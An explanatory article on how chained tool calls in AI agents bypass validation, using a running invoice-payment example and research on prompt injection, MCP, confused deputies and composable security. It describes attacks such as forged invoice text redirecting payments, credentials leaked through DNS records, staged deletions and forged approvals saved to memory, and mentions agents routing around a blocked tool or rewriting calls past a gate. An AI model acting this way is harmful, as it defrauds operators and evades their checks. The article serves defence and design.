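# Unsafe Tool Composition in AI Agents: Chained Tool Calls and Bypassed Validation

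## What is a tool chain, and what does it mean to validate between its steps?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools. A tool is any function the model can call to read data or to act, such as a web search, a file write or a payment. Most useful tasks need more than one call. For example, an agent that pays a bill has to read the bill first, and what it reads determines what it pays. These calls form a tool chain, a sequence in which later calls depend on the results or side effects of earlier ones.

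Unsafe composition occurs when each call in a chain is allowed but the chain as a whole breaks a security rule. For example, confidential records may end up on a public page, or text from a stranger's website may run as code. The usual protection is a validation step, a check between two calls that can stop the chain. Sometimes this check is missing or someone has deliberately turned it off.

For example, a company gives its agent three tools: `read_invoice` extracts the fields from a PDF, `find_supplier` looks up a supplier in the company's own records, and `schedule_payment` sends a payment instruction to the bank. An employee asks the agent to pay an invoice from a stationery supplier.

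### The agent loop

The model cannot itself open the PDF or reach the bank. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations, the model emits a structured request for one of them, and ordinary code carries it out. That code is the harness, the software around the model that registers tools, runs the model's calls and handles approvals.

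1. The harness sends the model the employee's request, together with a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a proposed call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, this holds a unique identifier, the name of the tool and a set of arguments. Here the tool is `read_invoice` and the argument is the location of the file.
3. The harness runs the tool and receives the supplier's name, an amount of £480, a due date and a bank account number.
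4. The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either proposes another call or writes a final answer.

On the next turn, the model proposes `schedule_payment`, with the amount, date and account number filled in from the result. On the turn after that, it reports that the payment is scheduled, and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a similar programming task in which Claude, the company's model, runs failing tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and then answers in text. Bigger jobs can chain dozens of calls, and Anthropic's development kit doesn't limit the number of turns unless the developer sets a limit.

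The harness handles each proposed call before anything happens, so it is the obvious place for a check. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, a system that checks agents' calls as they run, call it the natural enforcement point, but note that a program or remote service started by a call can have later effects that the harness never observes. The developer's harness also cannot check between calls to some tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own servers, because the model can search, read and search again before the developer's application receives anything.

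Blocking a call does not necessarily end a chain. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can intercept, change or block a call before it runs. If the call is blocked, the model receives the refusal as a tool result, and Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. For example, if the harness blocks `schedule_payment`, the agent might look for another tool that moves money.

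Older software also chained operations, but developers fixed the order. A nightly script that reads invoices, matches suppliers and issues payments runs those operations in the same order every time. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) distinguishes workflows, in which code sets the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. In a workflow, the developer knows where the steps are and can put a programmatic check, or gate, at any intermediate one. An agent picks tools and fills in arguments while it runs, and Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) note in *ChainFuzzer* that the sequence can vary between runs even when the inputs are similar. The three-step script has only two transitions to check, but an agent with 20 tools can call any of them after any other. That makes 380 ordered pairs of different tools, and a developer is unlikely to have considered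 each one.

### How one tool comes to depend on another

One of the two patterns Wu and colleagues describe is a direct dependency, where a field in one tool's output becomes an argument of a later call, as when the account number on the invoice is used in the payment. Only the model connects the two tools, and it may reformat or alter the value while copying it.

An indirect dependency runs through a carrier, such as a file, database record, cache or memory, where one tool writes data that another later reads. Suppose the agent saves the invoice's details in the company's ledger, and on Friday a different agent calls a tool that pays every ledger entry due that week. The payment still depends on the invoice, but the two calls are days apart, and the second call's only argument may be a date. Someone who inspects only Friday's call cannot tell that one of the account numbers came from an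 outsider's PDF.

The terms "source" and "sink" come from the analysis of data flow in ordinary programs. In a tool chain, a source is the point where untrusted or sensitive data enters, and a sink is the call where that data can do damage. In the payment task, `read_invoice` is a source of untrusted data, since anyone can send the company a PDF, and `schedule_payment` is a sink. `find_supplier` would be a source of sensitive data if the agent then put the company's supplier records into an outgoing email.

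### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. For example, the invoice's notes field might tell whoever processes it to send the money to a different account. A human clerk would see this as a claim made by the sender. But the model receives it in the same conversation as the employee's request, and in Anthropic's loop, tool results arrive in a message with the user's role, though in separately labeled blocks. If the model follows the instruction, it proposes a well-formed payment to the wrong account. Zhang and colleagues treat this kind of injection as one way to start a harmful chain. A misread digit in the scan would also misdirect the payment, as would an employee who set out to misuse the agent.

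### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools run by separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July release, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits. An application called the host runs the model and opens a separate client for each server. Under the MCP architecture, the host enforces security policy and consent, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers.

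That isolation protects privacy, but it also limits what a server can check. If the invoice reader and the payment tool sit on different servers, the payment server can inspect the account number it receives but cannot find out where the number came from, because only the host has both halves of the chain. The way MCP servers keep track of work in progress also complicates checking. The July release removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that must remember something between calls returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument next time. In an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), one tool creates a shopping basket and returns a basket number, and another uses that number to add items. The basket is then a carrier, and a check limited to the arguments of a later call covers only an opaque string, not the basket's contents.

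The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most validation to whoever builds on it. Its specification requires servers to validate tool inputs and sanitise outputs, but only recommends that a human be able to deny calls and that clients validate results before passing them to the model. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security review by the US National Security Agency (NSA), quotes the project's own statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The July release, two months after the review, tightened the rules on authorisation, but those changes concern how clients and servers establish who is calling, so a payment from a correctly identified caller can still go to the wrong account.

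### Five kinds of validation step

Developers use "validation" for tests that have little in common except that they run between two tool calls, so it helps to separate them by what each one checks for.

| Validation step | Question in the invoice task | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Is the amount a number, and is there an account number at all? | On the result of `read_invoice`, and again on the arguments of `schedule_payment` |
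| Content | Is the amount plausible, and does the account match the supplier's record? | On the values, before they reach `schedule_payment` |
| Origin | Did the account number come from company records or from an outsider's document? | The harness notes the origin at `read_invoice` and tests it at `schedule_payment` |
| Authority | Has someone entitled to do so allowed this payment? | In the harness or the payment server, before the payment runs |
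| Human approval | Does a person accept this payee, amount and date? | Last, just before the harness runs `schedule_payment` |

Format checks are the easiest to run and the most common. They compare data with a schema, a machine-readable list of the expected fields and their types. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires every tool to have a schema for its inputs. A schema for outputs is optional, but if a tool has one, the server's results must conform to it, and the specification recommends that clients check that they do. Data can match a schema and still be badly wrong. The output schema for an example weather tool in the specification requires the temperature to be a number, so a reading of 900 degrees would pass. A format check would also accept a fraudster's account number in place of a supplier's, because both have the same format.

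A content check examines the value itself. It can reject an invoice for £48,000 from a firm that normally bills £500, or scan the notes field for text that reads like a command. How much it catches depends on what its designer anticipated and what it can compare the value against. If `find_supplier` returns the account the company has paid for years, the comparison is strong. A new supplier has no record, so the check can't distinguish a forged invoice with a modest amount and polite wording from a genuine one.

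Checking where a value came from avoids some of this, because the check does not depend on whether the value looks suspicious. A company could rule that account numbers from incoming documents never reach `schedule_payment`. But the call itself does not show where its values came from, so something has to record the data's origin when it enters and keep that record until the data reaches the sink. Zhang and colleagues do this by storing fingerprints of short stretches of text from files, web pages and tool results as the agent reads them, then comparing later calls with those fingerprints. This method recognises copied text, but the match can fail if the model rewrites the text along the way. Knowing a value's origin also does not establish that the value is correct, since a company's own records can contain an old mistake.

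An authority check tests whether an action is allowed, while an origin check tests where the data came from, and neither can replace the other. Zhang and colleagues distinguish permission to read a value from permission to transmit it, and access to a tool from permission for a particular use of it. For example, a company may give the agent access to the payment tool but allow it to pay only listed suppliers, up to £1,000 at a time. The line "approved by finance" in a forged invoice should not count as approval, because in a sound design approvals come from the operator's settings or from an approval event in the harness, never from text in the conversation. Similarly, holding a basket's number does not prove that the caller may use the basket, so the Model Context Protocol guidance advises servers that know who is calling to check this permission on every call. An authority check does not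 catch bad data in a permitted action, such as a £480 payment to a listed supplier with the wrong account number.

Human approval can in principle cover all the rest, because a person may notice anything, but in practice the person judges what the screen displays. The prompt "Pay £480 to the stationery supplier?" leaves out the one field that matters. This is presumably why the Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call is sent. An approval must also apply only to what the person approved. Zhang and colleagues tie each approval to the exact arguments, with an expiry time and a fixed number of uses, so that a change of recipient triggers a new request. Approvals in deployed systems are often looser. The NSA found that a server the user has already connected can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval.

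### Absent, failed and bypassed checks

When a tool chain causes harm, any of three things may have happened at the point where a check should have stopped it, and accounts of incidents often don't distinguish between them.

The check may be missing. The company never wrote code to compare the invoice's account number with the supplier's record, so the wrong number went through. The NSA reports the same problem on a larger scale, with many MCP implementations omitting authentication entirely.

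The check may have run but given the wrong answer. In the payment example, the comparison matched the supplier's name but ignored the account number, so the payment went through. An employee who clicks "approve" without reading also belongs here, since the approval step took place. Zhang and colleagues report that an agent got data past their gate by rewriting the parameters of a call. They call this a bypass, but it belongs here too, because the gate examined the rewritten call and failed to detect what was in it.

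An employee or the agent may also have explicitly bypassed the check, which means deliberately disabling or skipping a validation step that exists. The comparison would have caught the wrong account, but an employee in a hurry had set the agent to a mode that skips it, or the agent had found the first tool blocked and paid through a second one that the comparison did not cover.

The line between a missing check and a bypassed one is not always sharp. If a product ships with its approval prompt switched off and a customer never turns it on, the check is effectively missing from that customer's chain, even though the vendor wrote the code. If the customer turned it on and an employee later turned it off, that is a bypass. The distinction matters because the repairs differ. A missing check has to be built, and a failed check needs a better rule or better data. Neither repair helps against a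 bypass, because the check already worked and the weakness is in the control over who or what can switch it off.

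## How can steps that are each permitted add up to harm?

A company can check every tool call and still lose money or data to a chain of permitted calls. Most checks examine one call at a time, but some harms depend on how the calls combine.

### The limit of a per-call check

A per-call check takes a tool's name and proposed arguments and returns "allow" or "block". *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls such a rule stateless because it depends only on information supplied with the request. The paper gives the example of a rule that denies any transfer above 10 credits. Ten transfers of 10 credits each would pass, moving 100 credits in total.

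A chain rule covers a whole sequence of tool calls, including their results and the data passed between them. Two examples are a limit of 50 credits a day and the earlier ban on sending payments to account numbers taken from incoming documents.

Suppose the agent from the invoice task proposes to pay the stationery supplier £480, into an account ending in 4471. That call could come at the end of either of these chains:

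| | Safe chain | Unsafe chain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the account number came from | `find_supplier` returned it from the company's records | `read_invoice` returned it from a forged PDF |
| Final call | `schedule_payment`: stationery supplier, £480, account ending 4471 | `schedule_payment`: stationery supplier, £480, account ending 4471 |
| Who owns the account | The supplier | A fraudster |

The final calls are identical, so a check that receives only the final call must return the same result for both. It either allows the fraud or blocks a legitimate payment. A more sophisticated rule doesn't help, because the call doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

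Checking the earlier calls in the same way doesn't help either, because the agent reads invoices every day and most are genuine. In general, if every call in a harmful chain also appears in some legitimate chain, per-call checks that allow all the legitimate chains must also allow the harmful one.

Some per-call checks could still stop the fraud. A company could block all payments, but then it could never pay anyone. Checking the call's contents against the supplier's record could also work, but only because it uses information from outside the call.

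A check is "per-call" if it receives only a single call, regardless of when it runs. A harness can apply a chain rule just before a single call if it has kept a record of what came earlier. This idea is older than AI agents. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on history-based access control, which established that the decision about an operation can depend on what happened before it. The paper also cites work on security automata, which are simple machines that track the steps taken so far and refuse any step that would break a rule.

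Sometimes no one can write a good per-call rule in advance. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a paper on a policy language for agents, a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". If the policy is a list of permitted tools, the tightest list that allows the task contains `list_transactions` and `send_money`. This list blocks irrelevant tools such as `send_email` but permits a payment of any amount to any account. The right recipient is in the transaction history, which the agent reads only after the task has started.

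An agent permitted to read confidential documents and send external email can use both permissions to leak the documents without exceeding either one. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore calls per-action authorisation "structurally insufficient".

The four patterns below all have this structure, but what connects the steps differs, so a check would need different information for each pattern.

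### Untrusted content becomes code

Wu and colleagues open with an example in which a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, writes the contents to a file and executes it. Each step is reasonable for the task. But anyone can publish a web page, and the last step runs a stranger's text with the agent's permissions.

The call that does the damage may contain only the path to a script, and the path would be the same if the user had written the script. A check on this final call would therefore have to open the script and know where its contents came from.

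This harm doesn't require prompt injection. The model can ignore every instruction on the web page and still cause it, because the user asked the model to find and apply a patch.

Developers can easily miss this pattern in testing. According to Wu and colleagues, existing tests for agents mostly try to trigger one unsafe call with an obviously malicious input. A chain whose steps all look ordinary passes these tests. Even when a single-tool test finds a weakness, it cannot show how outside content reached the tool, so the developer doesn't learn whether to fix the download step or the execution step.

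### Private data reaches an outside channel

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent follows a runbook (a document of maintenance instructions) and copies a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record. DNS, the Domain Name System, is the internet's directory of names and addresses. The value is the server's API credential, a secret that gives access to a service, and whoever controls the domain can read the record. Reading a file and updating a DNS record are both routine jobs, but together they give the credential to an outsider.

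A DNS update can carry data out of a company, but a reviewer listing the tools that can do this would probably include email and web posts and omit DNS updates.

A per-call check might still catch this leak, because many credentials have a recognisable format that a scan of outgoing values could flag. But it would probably miss a customer's name or a sales figure, which look like ordinary text. To catch those, the check would need a record that the value came from a confidential file.

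Private information can also leak without any outgoing call. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which measures how often agents attempt forbidden tool calls, describes a model that makes two permitted queries, one to a patient list and one to a medication database, and then combines the results into restricted information. By the paper's own account, its scoring would miss this because it evaluates each call in isolation. A harness that checks only tool calls would miss it too, because the disclosure is in the text the model writes afterwards.

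### Harmless changes destroy something together

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which a user leads an agent through a series of innocent-looking requests. In its main example, the user asks the agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive contains everything. Finally, the user says that disk space is low and asks the agent to delete all ZIP files, which are "usually just temporary downloads". This last deletion destroys the only remaining copy of the application.

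No untrusted data enters this chain. The attacker in *STAC* types requests into the ordinary user interface and cannot alter the tools or plant text in their results. A system that tracked the origin of every value would find only the user's requests and the company's file. No data leaves the company either, so a rule about outgoing data would not apply.

The harm depends on the state of the files when the third request arrives. By then, one of the archives is the last copy of an important document, and only the two earlier steps show this. The order also matters, because the document would have survived if the agent had deleted the old archives before compressing it.

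A cautious company could require human approval for every bulk deletion, a per-call check that would at least make someone stop and think. But the prompt "Delete all ZIP files?" doesn't mention the patent application, so the person would have to remember it or go and look. The same loss could happen by accident if three employees who shared an agent each made one of the requests in good faith.

### A claim of approval becomes authority

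Zhang and colleagues also describe a chain in which an agent copies a forged approval from an untrusted document into its persistent history, then may treat it as authority in a later task. In the invoice task, this might start with a PDF stating that finance has approved all payments to a certain account. The agent summarises the PDF and saves the summary to its memory. A week later, during another task, it searches its memory for an approval, finds one and pays.

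Saving a summary is harmless, and looking for an approval before paying is good practice. The problem is that the agent loses track of who wrote the sentence, so a week later an outsider's claim appears to be one of the agent's own notes. Tracking the origin of data can help if the record of origin survives both the save and the later search.

Genuine approvals can also cause problems. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines agents that reuse permissions from earlier, harmless tasks. The paper compares systems that store an approval for a tool, for a broader scope such as a parent resource, or for one exact resource. If the system stores only the tool, a user who once approved the deletion of a draft has in effect approved every later deletion, because each one matches the old permission.

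### Why reviewing tools one by one does not scale

A security team can review 15 tools individually, but those tools form 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of different tools and 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ordered triples. A sixteenth tool adds one more review and 30 more pairs. The tianpan.co blog post *Tool-Composition Privilege Escalation* compares reviewing tools only individually to clearing the nodes of a graph while ignoring its edges.

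Many agents have more than 15 tools. The 20 open-source applications that Wu and colleagues tested had 998 tools in total, an average of about 50 each. An application with 50 tools has 2,450 ordered pairs and 117,600 ordered triples of different tools.

These figures overstate the work in one respect, because most combinations are pointless or pass no data. Wu and colleagues worked backwards from the dangerous sinks and found 2,388 candidate chains across all 20 applications. A team can also write one rule for a whole class of tools, such as "after reading confidential data, send nothing outside". A few such rules can cover thousands of combinations, but someone has to label every tool correctly first, and the DNS example shows how easy it is to overlook a sink.

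In another respect, the figures are too low. They leave out chains that use a tool twice, and they count each pair of tools only once, even though the same pair can be safe with some arguments and dangerous with others. For example, an agent can use the same two tools to read a public price list and send an email as it would to read the payroll and send an email.

Investigators have a similar problem after an incident. According to a post on tianpan.co, most agent platforms log each call's name, arguments and result, but not which earlier result an argument came from. The post cites no survey to support "most", but on platforms that do log this way, someone investigating a leak would find only a list of permitted calls.

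### The confused deputy

Part of this problem has been known in computer security as the "confused deputy" since 1988. Norm Hardy's paper of that year, *The Confused Deputy*, describes how a compiler, a program that translates code, had destroyed a company's billing records about eleven years earlier. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

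Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could block writes to other directories, but users had good reasons to request them. It could block writes to the system directory, but some users had legitimate access to it. It could block writes to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the list of protected files whenever another was added.

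He concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who had given it the extra permission, and "had no way to keep them apart". An agent processing a forged invoice has the same problem. The fraudster supplies the account number, the company supplies the authority to pay, and the payment call doesn't record which part came from whom.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have needed to supply a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one. Similarly, a payment tool could refuse plain account numbers and accept only references issued from the company's supplier records. This would prevent payments based on a forged PDF, which can contain any account number but not a valid reference.

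In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave what they describe as the first formal definition of a program's freedom from confused deputy attacks. They also related it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data not influence trusted operations.

Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the extra permission. In the same way, an unchanged tool that passed its review can later become dangerous because someone has connected another tool to the agent.

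Muruaga describes the combination of reading a document and emailing it as a confused deputy at the level of action composition. That description fits well if outside text led the agent to send the email. It fits the patent application less well, because all three requests in that chain came through the user's own account. The agent used nobody else's authority, so keeping authorities separate would not have protected the file.

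### Do secure parts make a secure whole?

Hardy's case involved one program. Around the same time, researchers were asking whether connecting two secure systems always produces a secure one. They studied computers that handled both secret and unclassified information, where a user with low clearance should learn nothing about secret inputs. Daryl McCullough examined this question in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

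Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report that McCullough co-wrote, give a worked example with two small machines:

1. Machine A receives and sends any number of secret messages. At some point it outputs "stop", and then "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages there were before that. A user with low clearance can read only these outputs.
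2. This reveals nothing about the secret inputs. The machine's secret outputs count as well, and one extra output turns an odd total into an even one, so either answer is compatible with any series of inputs.
3. Machine B works in the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it. It is secure for the same reason.
4. Someone connects the two, so that each machine's secret outputs go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message between them now adds one to both totals.
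5. The totals can therefore differ only if secret messages came in from outside. If A outputs "odd" and B outputs "even", the user knows that there was at least one.

Each machine meets a precise definition of security, but together they leak information. The leak in this example is small, but according to the report, it isn't hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

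Whether connected parts form a secure system depends on which definition of security the parts satisfy. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property called restrictiveness, and connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything in the machine that affects what a low-clearance user can observe later. Machine B fails this requirement because a secret message just before "stop" changes its answer.

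Later work found more conditions of this kind. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that non-interference, an earlier, related property, survives composition if there is no feedback between the parts, and gave a special composition method for cases with feedback. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that a condition enforced by several practical programming tools can fail when two systems run side by side.

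These theorems apply to agents only by analogy. They concern secrecy, so they relate to the leaked credential but not the deleted archive, and they assume components with exact specifications, which language models don't have. But they do rule out the argument that an agent must be safe because each of its tools passed its own security review. Passing a review is not a property that carries over from individual tools to their combination.

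In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a result of this type directly for AI systems. Spera models a system as a set of capabilities and rules of the form "if all of these are present, that one becomes available". Suppose the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f, and f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but an agent with both can. This could not happen if every rule had a single precondition, because each capability the combined agent could reach would already be reachable by at least one of the other two agents.

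The proof is sound but very simple, and Spera notes that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and the paper lists a provisional patent on its methods. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 task records from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. The structure is therefore common in ordinary work, but those tasks are not necessarily dangerous. The model leaves out the order of steps, which decided whether the patent application survived.

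### Injection weaknesses

The bug-patch chain resembles one of the oldest types of software flaw, which MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists as *CWE-74*. The entry covers products that build a command, data structure or record from outside input and pass it to a downstream component without neutralising the parts that could change how that component interprets it. In the usual example, a visitor to a website types part of a command into a form where the program expects a name.

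One of the entry's examples resembles a tool chain. An automated job downloads a file submitted by an outside contributor, unpacks it, reads a value that should be a number, and stores it as a setting for a later job. The script never checks that the value is a number, so a contributor who supplies something longer can create an additional setting and get code to run in the later job. MITRE suggests checking that the value is numeric (a content check) or getting it from a more trusted source (an origin check).

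The entry also describes a prompt injection in which a user asks a chatbot to compare two catalogue entries and adds an extra instruction after one of their names. The suggested fix is to accept only text in the exact format of an entry number.

This repair works only when the input has a narrow format. A program can remove or escape the characters that have special meanings in a command language because there are a limited number of them. Ordinary prose has no such set of characters, so an agent that has to read free text, such as an invoice's notes field or a web page, can't rely on this method. CWE-74 also doesn't help with the patent application, where every component interpreted its input as intended.

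### What changes when a model picks the sequence

The main difference from older systems is that outside data can now influence which step comes next. A forged invoice sent to a fixed payment script can change the account number, but it can't make the script email the customer list. It might make an agent do so, because an agent chooses its next call based on context, which Muruaga points out includes untrusted documents and tool results.

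The older remedies also assume a fixed structure. Hardy wrote that finding the compiler's flaw would have required examining every situation in which it wrote a file. That was a lot of work, but the situations were all in the code. For an agent, no list of situations exists until it runs. McCullough's theorem concerns machines with known connections, whereas an agent can connect the same two tools differently on every task.

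A model that ignored nearly all injected instructions would make it much harder for outsiders to start a harmful chain. Muruaga argues that the problem would remain, because the permissions would still allow the harmful combination. The examples partly support this, since an agent can run a stranger's patch or delete the last archive while doing exactly what its user asked.

Many different sequences of steps can also produce the same harm. An agent could copy the credential into a second file before updating the DNS record, or split the credential across two records. Zhang and colleagues propose that, under a fixed policy, a defence should give consistent verdicts however the steps are divided, a property they call decomposition invariance. They present it as a research goal and acknowledge that their experiments do not establish it.

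## What does a legitimate pipeline do differently?

Software teams search for, fetch, save and execute other people's code every day, which are the same four steps as in the unsafe patch chain. The teams' version is acceptable because of the checks between the steps, many of which run automatically.

### The patch chain, rebuilt

Suppose the company's `read_invoice` tool crashes on some PDFs because of a bug in an open-source library. An employee asks the agent to find a patch and install it. In the unsafe version, the agent runs whatever it downloads. In the rebuilt version, the harness applies six checks along the way and keeps a log.

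Before the download, the harness compares the address with a list of approved sources, in this case the library's own release page. This stops the agent from using a patch from a forum post or an imitation site. The list has to be narrow, because approving all of a large code-hosting site would approve anyone who publishes there. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, which documents an agent that edits files and runs commands, describes lists whose entries can cover a whole site or only certain paths. An entry can also approve the request to an address separately from the response, which is useful because a request can carry private data out and a response can bring untrusted text in. A source list won't catch a bad patch on an approved page, for example after someone has taken over a maintainer's account.

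After the download, the harness computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does, and compares it with the value the maintainers published. A digital signature also shows that someone with the maintainers' private key signed the file. These checks catch files altered or swapped in transit. They don't assess the code itself, so they miss honest mistakes and malicious code signed with a stolen key. A hash published on the same page as the file is weak protection, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related attack on tools themselves, in which an attacker pushes a malicious update once users trust the tool. The paper cites earlier work that counters this attack with integrity checks borrowed from software package registries.

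The harness then parses the file. A patch has a narrow format, which names the files to change and lists the lines to remove and add. The parser can reject anything else, including a script, as well as any patch that changes files outside the library. The agent therefore makes a known kind of edit to a program that the company already runs, instead of executing a downloaded file directly. But the added lines are still code, and the parser, like any format check, will accept harmful code if it is in the right format.

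The pipeline then tests the patch in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection and no files except a copy of the library and some test PDFs. The test shows whether the patch fixes the crash, and the sandbox limits the damage if the new code deletes files or tries to contact an outside server. A short test misses code that causes harm only later. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), a paper on running MCP tools in an isolated runtime, points out that the test's output can also carry a prompt injection back to the model.

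A developer then reviews the patch, which shows exactly which lines were removed and added. Review can catch a change that passes every test but is wrong for the company, such as a "fix" that avoids the crash by skipping damaged pages and so loses invoice lines. Anthropic made a similar point in 2024, saying that automated tests help verify that agents' code works, but a person still has to judge whether it fits the wider system. A reviewer can miss a subtle flaw, especially after many approvals. The review covers only the version the developer saw, so the harness should record that version's hash and check that the code still matches it just before installing.

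The patched library runs with only the rights it needs. It has to open PDFs and return text, so it gets no network access or bank credentials. Any malicious code that survived the earlier checks can't send invoices to a stranger or make a payment itself. But it can still change an account number in the text the library returns. Only the comparison with the supplier's record, later in the payment chain, can catch that.

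The log records the address, hash, test results, reviewer and time of installation. It doesn't prevent anything by itself, but if a flaw in the patch comes to light next month, the company can use it to work out which invoices the patched library read. The agent must not have permission to edit the log, or a compromised chain could delete the evidence of what it did.

The checks overlap on purpose. For example, an attacker with a stolen signing key can pass the signature check, but the trial, the review and the limited rights still apply. The harness runs the checks because if the model compared the hashes itself, an instruction hidden in the downloaded text might lead it to report a false match.

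### Complete mediation and well-formed transactions

The main ideas behind this design are decades older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and requires a reliable way to identify who made each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

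For an agent, complete mediation means that the harness also checks retries, resumed tasks and calls from a second agent that the first one started. If it checks only the first attempt, a harmful call can go through on a retry.

Complete mediation deals with authority, however, so it would not stop a permitted payment to the account number on a forged invoice.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney dealt with the data itself in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that security research had concentrated on military secrecy and neglected fraud and error in business records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, sums up their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. (NIST is the US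 National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

A well-formed transaction can change data only in ways that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment out of one account needs a matching entry in another, so a clerk can't simply alter a balance. Clark and Wilson divide data into constrained items, whose integrity the system protects, and unconstrained items, such as whatever a user types. Only certified procedures may change constrained items. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must, for every possible value, either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it.

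In the patch chain, the downloaded file is unconstrained, the installed library is constrained, and the installer is the certified procedure. The installer accepts only patches that have the right hash and format, have passed a trial and have a named reviewer. The agent must have no other way to write to the library's directory, or it could bypass the installer.

"Every possible value" is a demanding standard. A patch parser can meet it when checking format, but a language model that judges whether a web page looks safe can't, because nobody can certify how the model will respond to every page. A sound pipeline therefore reduces free text to something narrow, such as a date or a supplier number, before it reaches an important tool.

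Clark and Wilson illustrate separation of duties with purchasing. Different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A fake invoice then fails because nobody ordered or received anything. If one agent does all four jobs, the company loses this protection, even if each of the agent's tools is a well-formed transaction. For the same reason, an agent that finds a patch should not also approve it or edit the list of approved sources.

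### What developers' documents recommend

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* applied part of this to language models in 2024. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the previous call's output, and ordinary code can check that output between calls. In one example, a model writes an outline, a gate checks that the outline meets certain criteria, and another call writes the document.

Anthropic also recommended designing a tool's arguments to make mistakes harder. Its own coding agent made errors with relative file paths, which depend on the current directory. After the company changed the tool to require absolute paths, the model used it without error.

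In an agent, the developer doesn't know the order of the calls, so more recent guidance puts the check at the tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent development kit, explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. Suppose the first agent hands the invoice to a second agent, which pays it, and a third writes the report. Neither kind of guardrail covers the payment. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

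An input guardrail can run before the agent starts or in parallel with it. OpenAI suggests the parallel setting when speed matters more than avoiding speculative work. If the chain of tool calls ends in a payment, a parallel check could finish too late to stop the payment.

For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI's advice is stricter. The harness should compare each sensitive call's target, action, arguments and caller with the written scope of the job, and refuse the call if the reviewer doesn't respond, which engineers call failing closed. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the reasoning in another of their principles, fail-safe defaults. A design mistake in a system that refuses by default usually causes a wrong refusal, which someone soon notices, whereas the same mistake in a system that permits by default can go unnoticed for a long time.

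Current products don't always refuse by default. AI SDK, another development kit, automatically runs the tools it can execute unless the developer sets an approval rule, according to its *Tool Approvals* documentation.

### When the model writes the chain as a program

In the loop described so far, every result returns to the model before the next call. Several companies now offer an alternative in which the model writes a short program that calls many tools and returns only the final result. In an example from Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, an agent must find which of 20 employees exceeded their budgets. The ordinary loop requires 20 passes through the model and adds thousands of expense lines to its context. A single script can do all 20 lookups and return only the names of those who overspent. In Anthropic's internal test with 75 tools, this method cut billed input by roughly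 38% with no change in accuracy.

The intermediate results no longer pass through the model. This improves security because text hidden in an expense line doesn't reach the model unless the program outputs it. But the model also can't detect an odd intermediate result, and a check that examines the conversation between steps can't inspect it either.

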